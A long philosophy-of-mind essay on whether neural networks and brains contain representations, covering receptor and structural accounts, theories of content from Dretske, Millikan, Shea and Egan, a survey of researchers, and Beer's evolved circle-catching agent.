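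Morgan points out that the argument shows only that being a receptor is not enough to make something a representation. A receptor could still be one for some further reason. Fruit flies, for example, have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid heat. A fly that uses these neurons to stay cool may also be using them to find out where the heat is. Whether a hidden unit represents anything therefore depends on what it does besides responding to the input that activates it most.

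### What a structural representation is

An old objection to the idea that representations resemble their objects is that a mental image of an orange isn't orange. Defenders of structural representation reply that the resemblance is between relations. On a road map, the dots for two nearby towns are close together but don't look like towns. The shared relations may also be in how the two things work. The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the example of Kelvin's tide predictor, which consisted of pulleys on levers and looked nothing like a tide.

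To make this exact, let f be a rule that pairs each element of the vehicle with an element of the target. The pairing preserves a relation R among the vehicle's elements if there is a relation S among the target's elements such that, for any a and b,

R(a, b) holds if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) holds

For the road map, R could be "is less than 2 cm from" and S "is less than 20 km from". If the pairing is one-to-one, leaves nothing out on either side and preserves all the relevant relations, it is an isomorphism. Morgan prefers the looser notion of a homomorphism because few useful maps match their territory perfectly. A homomorphism can pair several elements with the same one and leave out parts of the target.

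Paweł Gładziejewski, whose account Facchin considers the most demanding available, requires four things of a structural representation:

1. It has at least part of the structure of its target.
2. The system exploits this similarity to guide its actions toward the target.
3. The system can use it while out of contact with the target.
4. The system can detect errors in it.

A map of an unfamiliar city has all four features. A traveller can use it to plan a route before she arrives, and she learns that the map is wrong if she keeps getting lost when she follows it.

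Ramsey's requirement is weaker. He imagines toy cars that have to follow an S-shaped road. One has a rod on each side, and when something pushes a rod in, the wheels turn the other way. Another has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels to match the road. Ramsey regards the rods as receptors and the groove as a representation of the road. He thinks structural representations can pass his test because the groove guides the car without anything having to read it.

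### Four states and four places

Suppose that a network with two hidden units has learned about four places in a town, and goes into a different state for each:

| Place | Position (km east, km north) | Activations of the two units |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.10 |
| Bakery | 3, 0 | 0.58, 0.34 |
| School | 3, 4 | 0.26, 0.58 |
| Park | 0, 4 | 0.08, 0.34 |

The bakery is 3 km from home. The corresponding states differ by 0.18 in one unit and 0.24 in the other, so the distance between them is √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.3. The park is 4 km from home, and the distance between those states is 0.4. The same scale of 0.1 per kilometre holds for all six pairs of places, so the four states have the same structure as the four places, at least in terms of distance.

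But the distances don't determine which state goes with which place. If we pair each state with the place diagonally opposite, so that the state for home goes with the school and the state for the bakery goes with the park, all six distances match again. Something besides structure, such as which place puts the network into which state, must determine which pairing is correct.

### Why mappings are cheap

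A worse problem is that we can make the network's states match the town by choosing which relations to count. Suppose that training had instead left the network in the states (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), in the same order. The distances between these states are nothing like those between the places, but we can define new relations by listing pairs of states. We can say that the states for home and the bakery are "3-apart", as are those for the school and the park. The pairs for places 4 km apart are "4-apart", and the diagonal pairs are "5-apart". In mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so these are legitimate relations, and they match the distances in the town exactly.

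The same method works for any four distinct things, including four coins in a purse. There are 24 ways to pair four states with four places, and we can define relations that make any of them a match. So if the only requirement is that some relation be preserved, a network needs little more than enough different states to share the structure of a town.

It helps to require natural relations such as distance, but there is more than one natural way to compare states. Researchers often use the cosine, which measures how closely two patterns of activation agree in direction. In the table, the cosine is about 0.62 between home and the school and 0.46 between home and the park, so this measure wrongly places the park further from home than the school. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, defends the use of representations in neuroscience but grants that there is no single correct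 space in which to compare patterns of activity. Natural relations can also match by accident. Morgan notes that a New York subway map might have the same pattern of connections as some neurons in your brain without representing them.

Pim Haselager and his colleagues concluded in 2003 that isomorphism alone cannot settle whether a system has representations. They thought cognitive scientists had no workable way to settle this, which made the dispute between supporters and opponents of representation unproductive. Nelson Goodman had raised a more general difficulty in the 1960s. Resemblance is symmetric, like mutual information, so a town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, yet the town does not represent the map. Everything also resembles itself, but most things do not represent themselves.

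### The system must exploit the relations

Ramsey answers that what a structure models depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain how a rat finds its way home, the structure in its brain is a model of its surroundings, even if it also matches the arrangement of some stars. Morgan objects that, on this view, rats' maps weren't about anything in particular until scientists studied the rats.

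A better requirement is that the system itself uses the relations between its states. Suppose an agent at home wants to go to the bakery or the park, whichever is closer, and a later part of the network compares how far the state for each place is from the state for home. The distances are 0.3 for the bakery and 0.4 for the park, so the agent goes to the bakery. If we changed the state for the park to (0.24, 0.22), its distance would be only 0.2 and the agent would go to the park, which means the agent's choice depends on the relations between the states.

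A different agent might have learned a separate response for each combination of places. A small change to its state for the park would then make no difference to its behavior, as long as the network still treated it as the state for the park. Its states could have exactly the activations in the table, but the match in distances would not affect what it does. Neither agent responds to the relation "3-apart", so the requirement also rules out relations that we merely list. The requirement also meets Goodman's objection, because the agent uses its states to get around the town and not the other way round.

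Shea gives an example of a similarity that nobody exploits. Suppose vervet monkeys gave higher-pitched alarm calls for taller predators. Pitch would then match height, but the monkeys would respond to each call separately, without comparing pitches. The calls may well represent predators, but not because of this similarity.

### Are receptors any different?

Morgan argues that the notion of a structural representation, once spelled out, is the same as the notion of a receptor. He uses the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account, on which a structure in the brain represents something if there is a homomorphism between the two, if causes in the world maintain it, and if it guides the animal's behaviour toward that thing. Dretske sets nearly the same conditions but doesn't mention the homomorphism. A receptor, however, already has this homomorphism. For example, the fruit fly's neurons respond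 more or less strongly to different temperatures, so relations among their states match relations among the temperatures.

The body's daily clock counts as a representation on both Gallistel's and Dretske's accounts. It has a cycle of about 24 hours, daylight keeps it on time, and many activities depend on it. In a Somalian cavefish that has lived without sunlight for millions of years, the clock has drifted to a 47-hour cycle. It doesn't count as a representation on either account because it no longer responds to day and night. Plants also have daily clocks, so Morgan infers that neither account picks out anything distinctively mental, and that memory and imagination need a richer notion of representation.

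Nirshberg and Shapiro also denied in 2020 that receptors and structural representations differ in kind. The obvious reply is that receptors have the right structure but don't use it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined a thermostat whose strip has a different length at each of three temperatures but isn't longest at the hottest. The thermostat still works as long as each length triggers the right response.

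Facchin answers that the order in time still matters. If the temperature goes from low to medium to high, the strip has to go through the corresponding states in the same order, or the thermostat will malfunction. This is true, but it doesn't show that the thermostat uses the order. If the strip is in the state for "high" when the temperature is medium, that state is wrong whatever came before it. The order is right whenever each state occurs at the right time, and nothing in the thermostat responds to the order.

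But a real thermostat often has a dial. Turning it up changes how far the strip must bend before the heater switches off, which works only because hotter temperatures bend the strip further. This thermostat therefore uses the order of its states. So Morgan is right that some receptors are structural representations, but not that all of them are. Whether a receptor is one depends on whether anything in the system uses the relations among its states.

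### A smoke alarm that meets all four conditions

Facchin agrees that the two notions overlap but draws the opposite conclusion. He takes it as settled that receptors are not representations. Since some receptors meet Gładziejewski's four conditions, he argues, meeting them can't be enough to make something a representation.

Some of Facchin's evidence comes from robots. Harvey and his colleagues used artificial evolution to produce a robot that tracked a moving target. When the target was out of sight, the robot turned around to look for it, because one of its units fed its own noisy activity back to itself. Facchin counts this as use of a representation in the absence of its target. But the unit's activity carried no information about where the target was, so it's hard to see how that activity could stand in for the target. His example of error detection, a robot by Bovet, is better. Some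 of its units responded to the difference between the sensory input the robot received and the input it should have received given the rest of its activity, and this difference drove the motors.

Facchin's main example is an imaginary smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out. The alarm cannot detect these fumes, so an engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electricity while the fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the charge matches the amount of fumes even though the device has no contact with them. The engineer also adds a timer that stops the alarm if the temperature does not rise, since this suggests there was no fire. Facchin says the capacitor now meets all four conditions but is still only a battery that keeps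 a bell ringing.

The example depends on a judgement that people may not share. The engineer chose the capacitor because its charge runs down roughly as the fumes clear. If someone opens a window, the bell rings for too long, and it is at least natural to say that the device overestimates the fumes. The capacitor also seems no less like a representation than the groove in Ramsey's toy car, which cannot detect errors. Anyone who accepts the groove therefore has little reason to reject the capacitor, and rejecting both requires a further condition, which Facchin's example does not identify.

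### Do trained networks pass the test?

Several philosophers reply to Ramsey that trained networks do contain structural representations. Garzón and Rodriguez pointed out in 2009 that the distances between patterns of hidden activity in a trained network reflect similarities among the things it classifies. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie reversed Ramsey's division. They thought that networks represent by resemblance and that classical systems do not, because a computer's symbols are nothing like the things they stand for.

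In an ordinary classifier, the distances between hidden states affect the label, unlike the similarity of the vervets' calls, which isn't used. If a new picture of a cat produces a hidden state close to those for familiar cats, the output layer will usually call it a cat, because nearby states tend to fall on the same side of the boundaries it draws. But the network may not use every similarity an investigator finds. For example, the states for cats may be closer to those for dogs than to those for trucks without this affecting any label.

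Poldrack goes further and argues that any intelligent system must have representations. His example is a grey photograph of his cat in a hat, with about 1.5 million pixels. Each pixel can have 256 levels of brightness, so the number of possible pictures of that size is 256 multiplied by itself about 1.5 million times. His argument is roughly this:

1. The number of possible inputs grows so quickly with the number of dimensions that no system could learn the right response to each one separately.
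2. A system that responds well to new inputs must therefore make assumptions about which inputs belong together.
3. The assumptions help only if they fit the world. For example, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if it moves three pixels down.
4. So an intelligent system must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world.

The first three steps are persuasive, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The image networks that Poldrack discusses apply the same weights to every patch of a picture, which suits a world where a cat can be anywhere in view. This assumption about where objects appear is built into the network's wiring rather than any of its states, so Ramsey would call it tacit and deny that it represents anything. Poldrack needs evidence about the states themselves to show that they also reflect the world.

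Poldrack's evidence comes mostly from the 2010s. In artificial neural networks that process pictures, early layers best predicted activity in early parts of a monkey's visual system, and later layers best predicted activity in later parts. This is good evidence that networks and brains process pictures in similar ways, but both could do so with receptors, states that merely respond reliably to a particular cause. Poldrack also argues that neural states can do their job without their usual cause, since experimenters have made a mouse behave as if it saw something by stimulating its visual cortex. But holding a match to a thermostat makes it behave as if the room were hot, and Ramsey would not conclude that its bimetallic strip is a representation.

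As an example of error, Poldrack cites pictures of pandas that networks label as gibbons after changes too small for people to notice. He says this is clearly a mistake because the network's trainers gave it the task of labelling pictures correctly. That makes the error depend on the network's function, not on any structure it shares with pandas.

### Two states and one difference

The switch has only two resting states, so it has very little structure to share. The higher state corresponds to the side further to the right, so the pairing preserves one relation. The opposite pairing would also preserve one relation, matching "higher" with "further to the left".

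Ramsey would call x a receptor that stays on after its cause has gone. Morgan thinks receptors with only two states can represent, though crudely. He compares them to the oil light in a car, which measures something just as a fuel gauge does but makes fewer distinctions.

The switch meets Gładziejewski's condition on absence, since x goes on steering the agent after the flash is over. It fails on error, because the agent cannot discover that noise has flipped x. It also fails on structure, which the agent does not exploit. Raising the self-weight from 2 to 3 moves the resting states further apart, from about ±0.957 to about ±0.995, but the agent steers exactly as before, because the steering depends only on the sign of x and involves no comparison between the two states.

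An agent with a single switch can only turn one way or the other. Suppose instead that it had a resting state for each of many directions, with similar states for similar directions, and used the difference between the stored direction and its present heading to decide how far to turn. It would then be exploiting the relations among its states. Some ring-shaped circuits in brains seem to work roughly like this.

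## What fixes content: the history of use or the investigator's purposes

A network's states can match the layout of a town without determining which state stands for which place. Philosophers have given two opposed accounts of what does determine this. On one, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because tracking that thing helped the system or its ancestors. On the other, investigators attribute content to a state because doing so helps them explain what interests them. On the first account, the frog's bug detectors had content long before anyone studied them, but on the second they didn't.

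### The disjunction problem

The simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it cannot explain how someone mistakes a newspaper for a cat. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a similar case to introduce a problem that Jerry Fodor raised. Suppose that dogs cause a pattern of brain activity, but a horse in poor light can also cause it. The theory provides no reason to say that the activity represents dogs rather than "dogs or horses in poor light", and if it represents "dogs or horses in poor light", it is correct when the horse causes it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or", replaces the content that could have been false.

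Choosing the content that correlates best with the state doesn't help, because it leaves no room for error. When noise leaves the one-unit switch in the wrong state one time in ten, the sign of x carries only about 0.53 bits about the side of the last flash. But x is positive exactly when either the last flash was on the right and noise has not reversed the switch, or the last flash was on the left and noise has reversed it. The sign of x therefore carries a full bit about this more complicated condition and could never misrepresent it.

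The simple theory also has trouble with distance, because a brain state has both near and distant causes. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the brain activity. The retinal image is a more reliable cause of that activity than the dog is. Counting only causes under ideal conditions would require specifying which conditions are ideal. Good light is ideal for seeing dogs but irrelevant to hearing them, so we seem to need to know what the state represents before we can choose the conditions.

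### Dretske, Millikan and Shea on function

Functions look promising as a way to fix content because things can fail to perform them. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The state must depend on some condition, and it must do something for the system because of that dependence. Suppose a rat gets food only if it presses a lever while a tone is sounding. Before training, some state of its brain already responds to the tone but doesn't affect its paws. Training connects this state to pressing because the state occurs with the tone. The state then has the function of indicating the tone, so it misrepresents if it occurs in silence.

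Ramsey objected that failing at a function is not the same as being false. A heart with an irregular beat malfunctions but doesn't misrepresent anything. Dretske can answer that the heart's function is to pump, whereas the state's function is to indicate, and that error is a failure to indicate correctly. This reply doesn't address the example of the gun's firing pin.

Ruth Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at its consumer, the system that responds to it. She asks what had to be true when the consumer's response did some good and so helped to keep the arrangement going. A state can therefore be wrong most of the time. Suppose a small bird flees whenever a shadow passes over it, and nine in ten shadows come from clouds and pigeons. Fleeing helped the bird's ancestors only when there was a hawk. On Millikan's view, the state that makes the bird flee represents a hawk, although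 it is false nine times in ten and is a poor indicator of hawks.

Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. The system must produce some outcome in varied circumstances, and natural selection, learning or design must have stabilised that outcome, so that the system behaves as it does partly because this behaviour led to the outcome before. The system's internal states stand in many relations to the world, including correlations and the kind of shared structure that a map has with the area it depicts. A state's content comes from whichever of these relations explains how the system achieves the outcome. Shea thus still requires the system to exploit a relation, and uses the system's history to determine what it exploits the relation for. Training also counts as history, so, as Landau and Keren point out, an artificial network that never evolved could have states with content.

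### What a frog's fly detector represents

The frog's bug detectors, which make it snap, fire just as well for a moving metal pellet as for a fly. Suppose that four small, dark, moving things pass in front of a frog. Whether the cells are right depends on which content we give them:

| Content | Edible fly | Edible beetle | Poisoned fly | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small dark thing is moving | true | true | true | true |
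| A fly is there | true | false | true | false |
| Food is there | true | true | false | false |

On Millikan's theory, the frog's cells represent food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed something nutritious. Dretske's theory allows more than one answer, because small dark moving things were nearly always insects in the ponds where frogs evolved. By indicating one, the cells also indicated the other, and both facts help explain why frogs have them. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes a similar disagreement about toads. The philosopher Karen Neander says the toad's cells represent moving wormlike stimuli, while Shea says they represent nutritious flying objects.

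The argument for "food" is that frogs survived because they caught food, not because what they caught was dark and moving. The argument for the first row is that nothing goes wrong in the frog's eye when a pellet passes, since the cells respond as they do in every healthy frog, and no frog can see poison. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a state can be false without a malfunction, as when someone with perfect eyesight takes a wax apple for a real one. Appeals to function rule out many contents, including "fly or pellet" on Millikan's account, since no frog ever benefited from a pellet. They leave a few candidates, and the theorists choose among these according to what they want the content to explain.

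### Swampman and the accidental switch

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" behaves just as the person would, but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, his brain states have no content, so he isn't thinking about anything even when he seems to be thinking about lunch. Many people find this hard to believe.

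The one-unit switch illustrates the argument more simply than a human being does. Suppose an engineer tried thousands of circuits in small agents that recharge at lamps, and kept the switch because agents with it reached the lamps. Elsewhere, parts fall off a shelf and happen to form an identical agent. Both switches obey the same equation. After a flash on the right, noise flips both switches, and both agents turn left. According to the historical theories, the first switch now misrepresents the side of the flash, while the second doesn't represent anything.

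Many ordinary properties depend on history, which makes this verdict less strange than it first seems. A dent that rain made in the mud is not a footprint, even if it is shaped exactly like a foot. History also explains why the engineer's agent counts as making a mistake when it fails to reach the lamps. Nobody built or kept the accidental agent for any purpose, so it is hard to say what it got wrong by turning left.

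A better objection is that the two agents move in exactly the same way, so the content that only one of them has seems to make no difference to what they do. Defenders of history can reply that content explains why the agent has a switch that moves it that way, not the individual movements, which the equation already explains. That is a real explanation, but it gives content a smaller role than most people expect beliefs to play. When we say that someone went to the drawer because she believed her keys were there, we mean to explain that particular trip.

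According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but says that he acquires it once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. The accidental agent could acquire content in a similar way if the lamps recharged its battery and it kept running only because it steered toward them. There would be no exact moment at which x began to represent, but we accept vague boundaries elsewhere. The first successful trip is more awkward for this view. It happened in the same way as the hundredth, but only the later trips can be explained by what x represents, because the early ones gave x its content.

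History can also determine what a state represents when present correlations don't. If the lamp on the right is the only one near a window, x carries information about the window too. But the engineer's agents kept running because lamps charged their batteries, and the window didn't help them, so x is about the lamps. It is harder to settle whether x is a report or an instruction. *Representation Re-construed* summarises Millikan's answer, that some states are both. These states, which she called "pushmi-pullyu" representations, indicate how things are and cause an appropriate response at the same time. On this view, x means both that the last flash was on the right and that the agent should turn right, and an agent this simple has no separate states for the two.

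### Harvey's rule

Inman Harvey, who worked on evolving robot controllers at the University of Sussex, thought that talk of representation usually leaves out the people or things that do the representing. In *Untimed and Misrepresented*, Harvey (1992) proposed putting every claim in the form "P is used by Q to represent R to S" and then asking who Q and S are. When a programmer names a variable "pop_size", she uses it to represent the size of a population to herself and to anyone else who reads the program. Harvey thought it made no sense to ask what a symbol represents without saying to whom, because the same symbol can represent different things to different communities. His example is a red traffic light, which he says meant "go" in Mao's China.

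Nobody decides what a network's hidden units represent, but Harvey allowed that one part of the network could use a representation to communicate with another. For example, one layer might use a pattern of activation to represent something to the next. But someone first has to divide the network into communicating parts, and he thought there were usually many ways to do this, with little reason to prefer one over another. He concluded that a network has internal representations only relative to a division that an observer has chosen.

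He considered the suggestion that some divisions are natural because the parts have many connections inside them and few between them. The most common division, into layers, doesn't fit this description. If two layers have 100 units each and every unit in the first connects to every unit in the second, there are 10,000 connections between the layers and none within them.

We can also divide the switch in several ways without changing its equation. If the light sensors and the unit are Q and the steering is S, then x represents the side of the flash to the steering. But the unit also feeds back to itself, so Q could be the unit now and S the same unit a moment later. Or we could treat the agent as a single part, in which case it has no internal representations.

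Harvey's question is worth asking of any claim about hidden states, but his conclusion is too strong, because experiments can favour one division over another. If an experimenter cuts the wire from the unit to the motors, the agent still stores which side the flash was on but no longer steers by it. If she instead cuts the unit's connection to itself, the agent responds to a light while it is on and soon forgets it. These facts don't depend on how anyone describes the agent, and Bechtel relied on such facts when he said the governor's valve uses the angle of the arms.

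Some systems may not divide so neatly into parts that send information and parts that receive it. Harvey points out that far more fibres run back from the visual cortex to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station for signals from the eye, than run to it from the retina. This makes it unclear which part is informing which. He says that whether talk of representation is useful in a given case is an experimental matter. A realist can agree, and say that some brains and networks, or some parts of them, contain representations and others do not.

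Harvey also wanted anyone who claims that P represents R to suggest how the convention arose. Millikan's theory does this for parts of an organism, because selection can shape a producer and a consumer together so that the consumer responds suitably to what the producer does. Her producer and consumer are in effect Harvey's Q and S, but she thinks evolution, not an observer, gives them those roles.

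### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan has developed the most detailed version of the view that content depends on investigators. She sums up her 2025 book in three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. Calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. And when we attribute content to a state, we always do so for practical purposes.

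Egan does not deny that there are representational vehicles. Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that her account has two mappings. One picks out the physical states that matter, and the other pairs those states with the values of a mathematical function. How the function relates to the outside world is a separate matter, which she calls a gloss.

Egan's main example is the vision scientist David Marr's theory of edge detection. In that theory, apart from some smoothing, the visual system works out how sharply the brightness changes at each point. In one dimension, suppose the brightness values are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each of the four points with neighbours on both sides, the calculation adds the neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 40, −40, 0, and the sign changes where the brightness jumps. The calculation would be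 the same if the numbers came from a row of microphones. On Egan's view, the theory proper is the claim that the system computes this function, and we add that its states represent edges because we want to know how people see where one object stops and another begins.

The gloss connects the calculation to the ability we wanted to explain, picks out the part of the causal chain that matters to us, and can stand in for something we have yet to discover. But since it lies outside the theory, Egan thinks philosophers don't have to find anything in nature that makes it true. Orlandi reports that Egan thinks neither content proposed for the toad is strictly correct. "Nutritious flying object" suits someone who wants to know how the toad's visual system evolved, and "moving wormlike stimulus" suits someone who studies how it works now.

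Orlandi is not persuaded by this argument, and the objection seems right. Being unable to say exactly what the cells represent doesn't show that they represent nothing. No explanatory purpose would make a toad's cells represent Paris. The fact that the same kind of state could have had another content also doesn't show that it has none of its own here. Someone using an aneroid barometer to measure altitude really is measuring altitude, even though the same instrument can serve as a tyre gauge.

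### Can a gloss explain success?

Realists also argue that if the toad's cells do not really represent anything, it seems lucky that we can predict and explain what toads do by saying that the cells represent prey. A label that we add for our own convenience cannot make the toad's snapping succeed.

Egan can reply that the success can be explained without appealing to content. The equation for x and the lamp's position explain why the agent reaches the lamp, without treating anything in the agent as true or false. Success in vision can be explained the same way. The edges of objects usually produce sharp changes in brightness, so a system that finds such changes will usually find edges.

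The realist may say, as with the two kinds of governor, that a representational description also covers agents that are built from different parts but share a state that matches the side of the flash and steers them. Egan can accept this generalisation too, as long as "matches" means only that the state and the side are correlated. But the correlation gives her no reason to call a mismatch a mistake. That reason has to come from our interest in whether the agent reaches the lamps.

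The historical theories have an advantage here. The engineer's agents ran out of power if they missed the lamps, whether or not anyone was watching, and frogs that snapped at the wrong things went hungry even before there were biologists to study them. So there is a standard of success that investigators did not supply. But that standard doesn't settle whether the content is "lamp", "light" or "source of power", and Egan's description of what investigators do seems accurate for distinctions this fine. She has argued that even Shea's theory contains a pragmatic element that he overlooked, and that the theory leaves content with nothing to explain. Shea has published a reply to both charges.

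Mace and Roskies raise another objection to Egan, who is a realist about vehicles but treats content pragmatically. They argue that neuroscientists cannot find the vehicles without first assuming a content. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally take those signals to represent it. Further work may lead them to revise both the signal and the content, for instance by looking at the timing of a cell's firing rather than its rate, or at a whole population rather than one cell. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan must either treat vehicles pragmatically too or become a realist about both. Egan could answer that a finished theory may leave out assumptions that were necessary for finding it. Mace and Roskies grant that this may be possible, but think it poorly describes a science in which such assumptions are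 everywhere.

### Systems that we see as organisms

*Representation Re-construed* answers Ramsey's complaint about firing pins with an account of when scientists call something a representation. Scientists don't say that guns contain representations, and the paper's explanation is that they attribute representations only to systems they see as organisms. To see something as an organism is to attribute goals and behaviour to it, and to believe that its behaviour serves those goals and that mechanisms inside it produce the behaviour. A state of one of those mechanisms then represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it, under a description that bears on the goals. On this account, the frog's cells represent insects and not pellets because insects matter to frogs.

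The account handles borderline cases well. Herbert, a robot that wandered around an MIT laboratory collecting soda cans, had sensors that responded to cans. People are about as willing to say that Herbert represented the cans as they are to treat it as having its own goals.

This account and the historical theories differ on the two switches. The agent that fell off the shelf heads for lamps as purposefully as the engineer's does, so anyone who sees one as an organism will see the other as one too, and will attribute the same representations to both. The paper claims only to describe when people attribute representations, and leaves open whether the representations really exist. It also admits that it puts few limits on which goals we may attribute. Someone who sees a robot vacuum cleaner as an organism, but not a thermostat, would need a better reason than the vacuum cleaner's movement.

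### What 520 researchers said

If content depends partly on what investigators do, surveys of investigators are relevant. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, sent 14,338 recruitment emails and also advertised their survey online. Of the 736 people who completed it, 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers remained in the analysis after exclusions. Each participant read about imaginary experiments in which part of a person's brain responds to pictures of faces. They then rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with six descriptions of the brain activity: that it represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, responds to it, processes it, or carries information about it.

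A very large majority in every discipline said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged whether a particular piece of brain activity represented faces, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered in the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them.

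In the experiments, it made very little difference whether the activity was in a single neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses, but for neuroscientists the effect was small and not statistically significant. Telling participants that a wider network used the activity had no detectable effect on their willingness to use the word. In the last experiment, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation, but on average neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed that it was one.

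Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that researchers may not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it. They suggested reforming the concept or abandoning it. In a later *Precis* of their paper, they added the option of leaving it vague, since a loose word may help different disciplines talk to one another, as "gene" has in biology.

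### The replies, and what a survey can show

Richmond (2023), in a commentary that shares the survey's title, objected that sorting things into kinds is only one use for a concept. Engineers model traffic as a fluid without believing that it is one, and surveying them on whether it is would tell us little about why the model works. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, pointed out that the experiment about function described only what the activity did within a network, not what it had evolved to do. The theories of Dretske and Millikan concern evolved function, so the survey did not test them. He suggested comparing activity in an evolutionarily old network with activity in a smaller one found in only one species.

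Others disagreed about whether vagueness is a problem. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*, see the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go?*, calls deliberate imprecision a sad fate for such an important concept. On the podcast *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains* (2025), he said that anyone who spent a week with him on a neurology ward would stop doubting that mental representations exist. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen researchers, including Krakauer, proposed cataloguing the word's senses, from a mere correlation between a neuron and a stimulus to a model of the world that someone can use when the things it models aren't present.

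The survey is good evidence that researchers don't share a definition of representation, but it can't show which definition is right. The middle answers can also be read more charitably. On any of the historical theories, someone who knows only that a brain area responds to faces does not yet know whether it represents them, so "neither agree nor disagree" is the correct answer. Scientists may be reluctant to speak of error for a similar reason. One reader suggested that they want to know much more about what a brain area does before they say it has made a mistake, and Favela and Machery replied that their data could not exclude this.

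The survey bears more directly on claims about how scientists use the word. *Representation Re-construed* implies that respondents should have been willing to say "represents" here, because people are organisms, recognising faces is something they do, and the activity reliably followed the faces. But the average answer was neutral. Perhaps researchers use the word more freely in their own papers than in a questionnaire. That would fit Egan's view that we attribute content when it helps us to explain something, since the respondents had nothing to explain.

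## What small evolved agents and brain circuits show

The respondents in Favela and Machery's survey read only a few sentences about an imaginary brain area. In a small simulated agent, researchers can record and change any variable. Such agents are therefore good for asking Chemero's question of whether calling a state a representation explains anything more once we know the dynamics. Neuroscientists now understand a few brain circuits well enough to ask the same question about them.

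### An agent that catches circles

The best-known agent of this kind catches circles and avoids diamonds. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses it as a case of "minimally cognitive behavior", the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition. The agent is a disc that slides left and right while objects fall toward it one at a time. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, each with its own sensory neuron. When a ray hits an object, its neuron receives an input that is stronger the closer the object is. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which also connect to one another and to themselves. The interneurons drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions.

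Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connection weights and the neurons' other settings. It favoured networks whose agents ended up close to circles and far from diamonds over 24 trials. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on those trials and 97.08% on 10,000 others with random starting positions.

The agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent stops, but under a diamond it swings away. It distinguishes the two mostly by width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and when Beer tried other shapes, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33. Beer found no clear moment of decision. When he swapped one object for the other partway through the fall, the agent seemed committed at some moments and uncommitted again later, until the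 catch or escape was nearly complete.

To explain this, Beer imagined holding an object still at each point in the agent's view and calculated the steady speed the agent would reach. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves toward the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops. In a real trial, the object and agent are both moving and the neurons take time to respond, so the agent lags behind the map and overshoots, which produces the scanning. Under a circle, it eventually enters the central region with too little momentum in its neurons to carry it out again. A diamond is wider, which enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, so it leaves before it can settle in the center.

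Beer tested predictions from his analysis. The agent wrongly caught some objects slightly narrower than a diamond. From the way its paths shifted with width, he predicted that it would make the same mistake in two further ranges of width, with diamonds larger than any it had met, and it did. He also traced the agent's final stop under a circle to one interneuron that inhibits another. When he cut that connection just as the agent entered the central region, it avoided the circles, as he had predicted.

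### Why Beer found no representations

Beer declined to call any of the agent's neural states representations. He found no neuron or combination of neurons that stood for a circle, a corner or even the object's width. The interneurons were active several times in both kinds of trial, and the effect of their activity depended on the situation. He also did not accept that a system needs representations for its behavior to depend on more than its present stimuli. Any system whose internal state changes slowly enough will respond to the same stimulus differently depending on its past, and few people want to call every internal state a representation. He thought of the agent's mistakes as a loss of coordination, like a juggler's mistimed throw, rather than as false states.

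The information inequality still applies, however. Late in a trial the agent is usually still under a circle but moving away from a diamond, so its neurons must carry some information about which object is present, which is enough for a mediating state. Beer's better point is that no state seems to play the same role throughout a trial. If a neuron's activity contributes to different parts of the manoeuvre with both objects, it is hard to say that the activity means "wide".

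In *Making Room for Representation*, Bullock (2003) asked whether Beer's methods could have revealed a representation if there had been one. If a dynamical analysis would find none even in a program that plainly manipulates symbols, it is no surprise that it finds none in Beer's agents. Bullock also pointed out that an agent's representations might concern features of the world that matter to its workings but don't appear in our description of the task.

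The one-unit switch and Elman's language network partly answer Bullock's question, since analyzing their state spaces does reveal states that track one particular feature. Methods like Beer's can therefore find such states, so his finding none is some evidence that there were none. Bullock's other point is harder to answer, since Beer could look only for features he had thought of.

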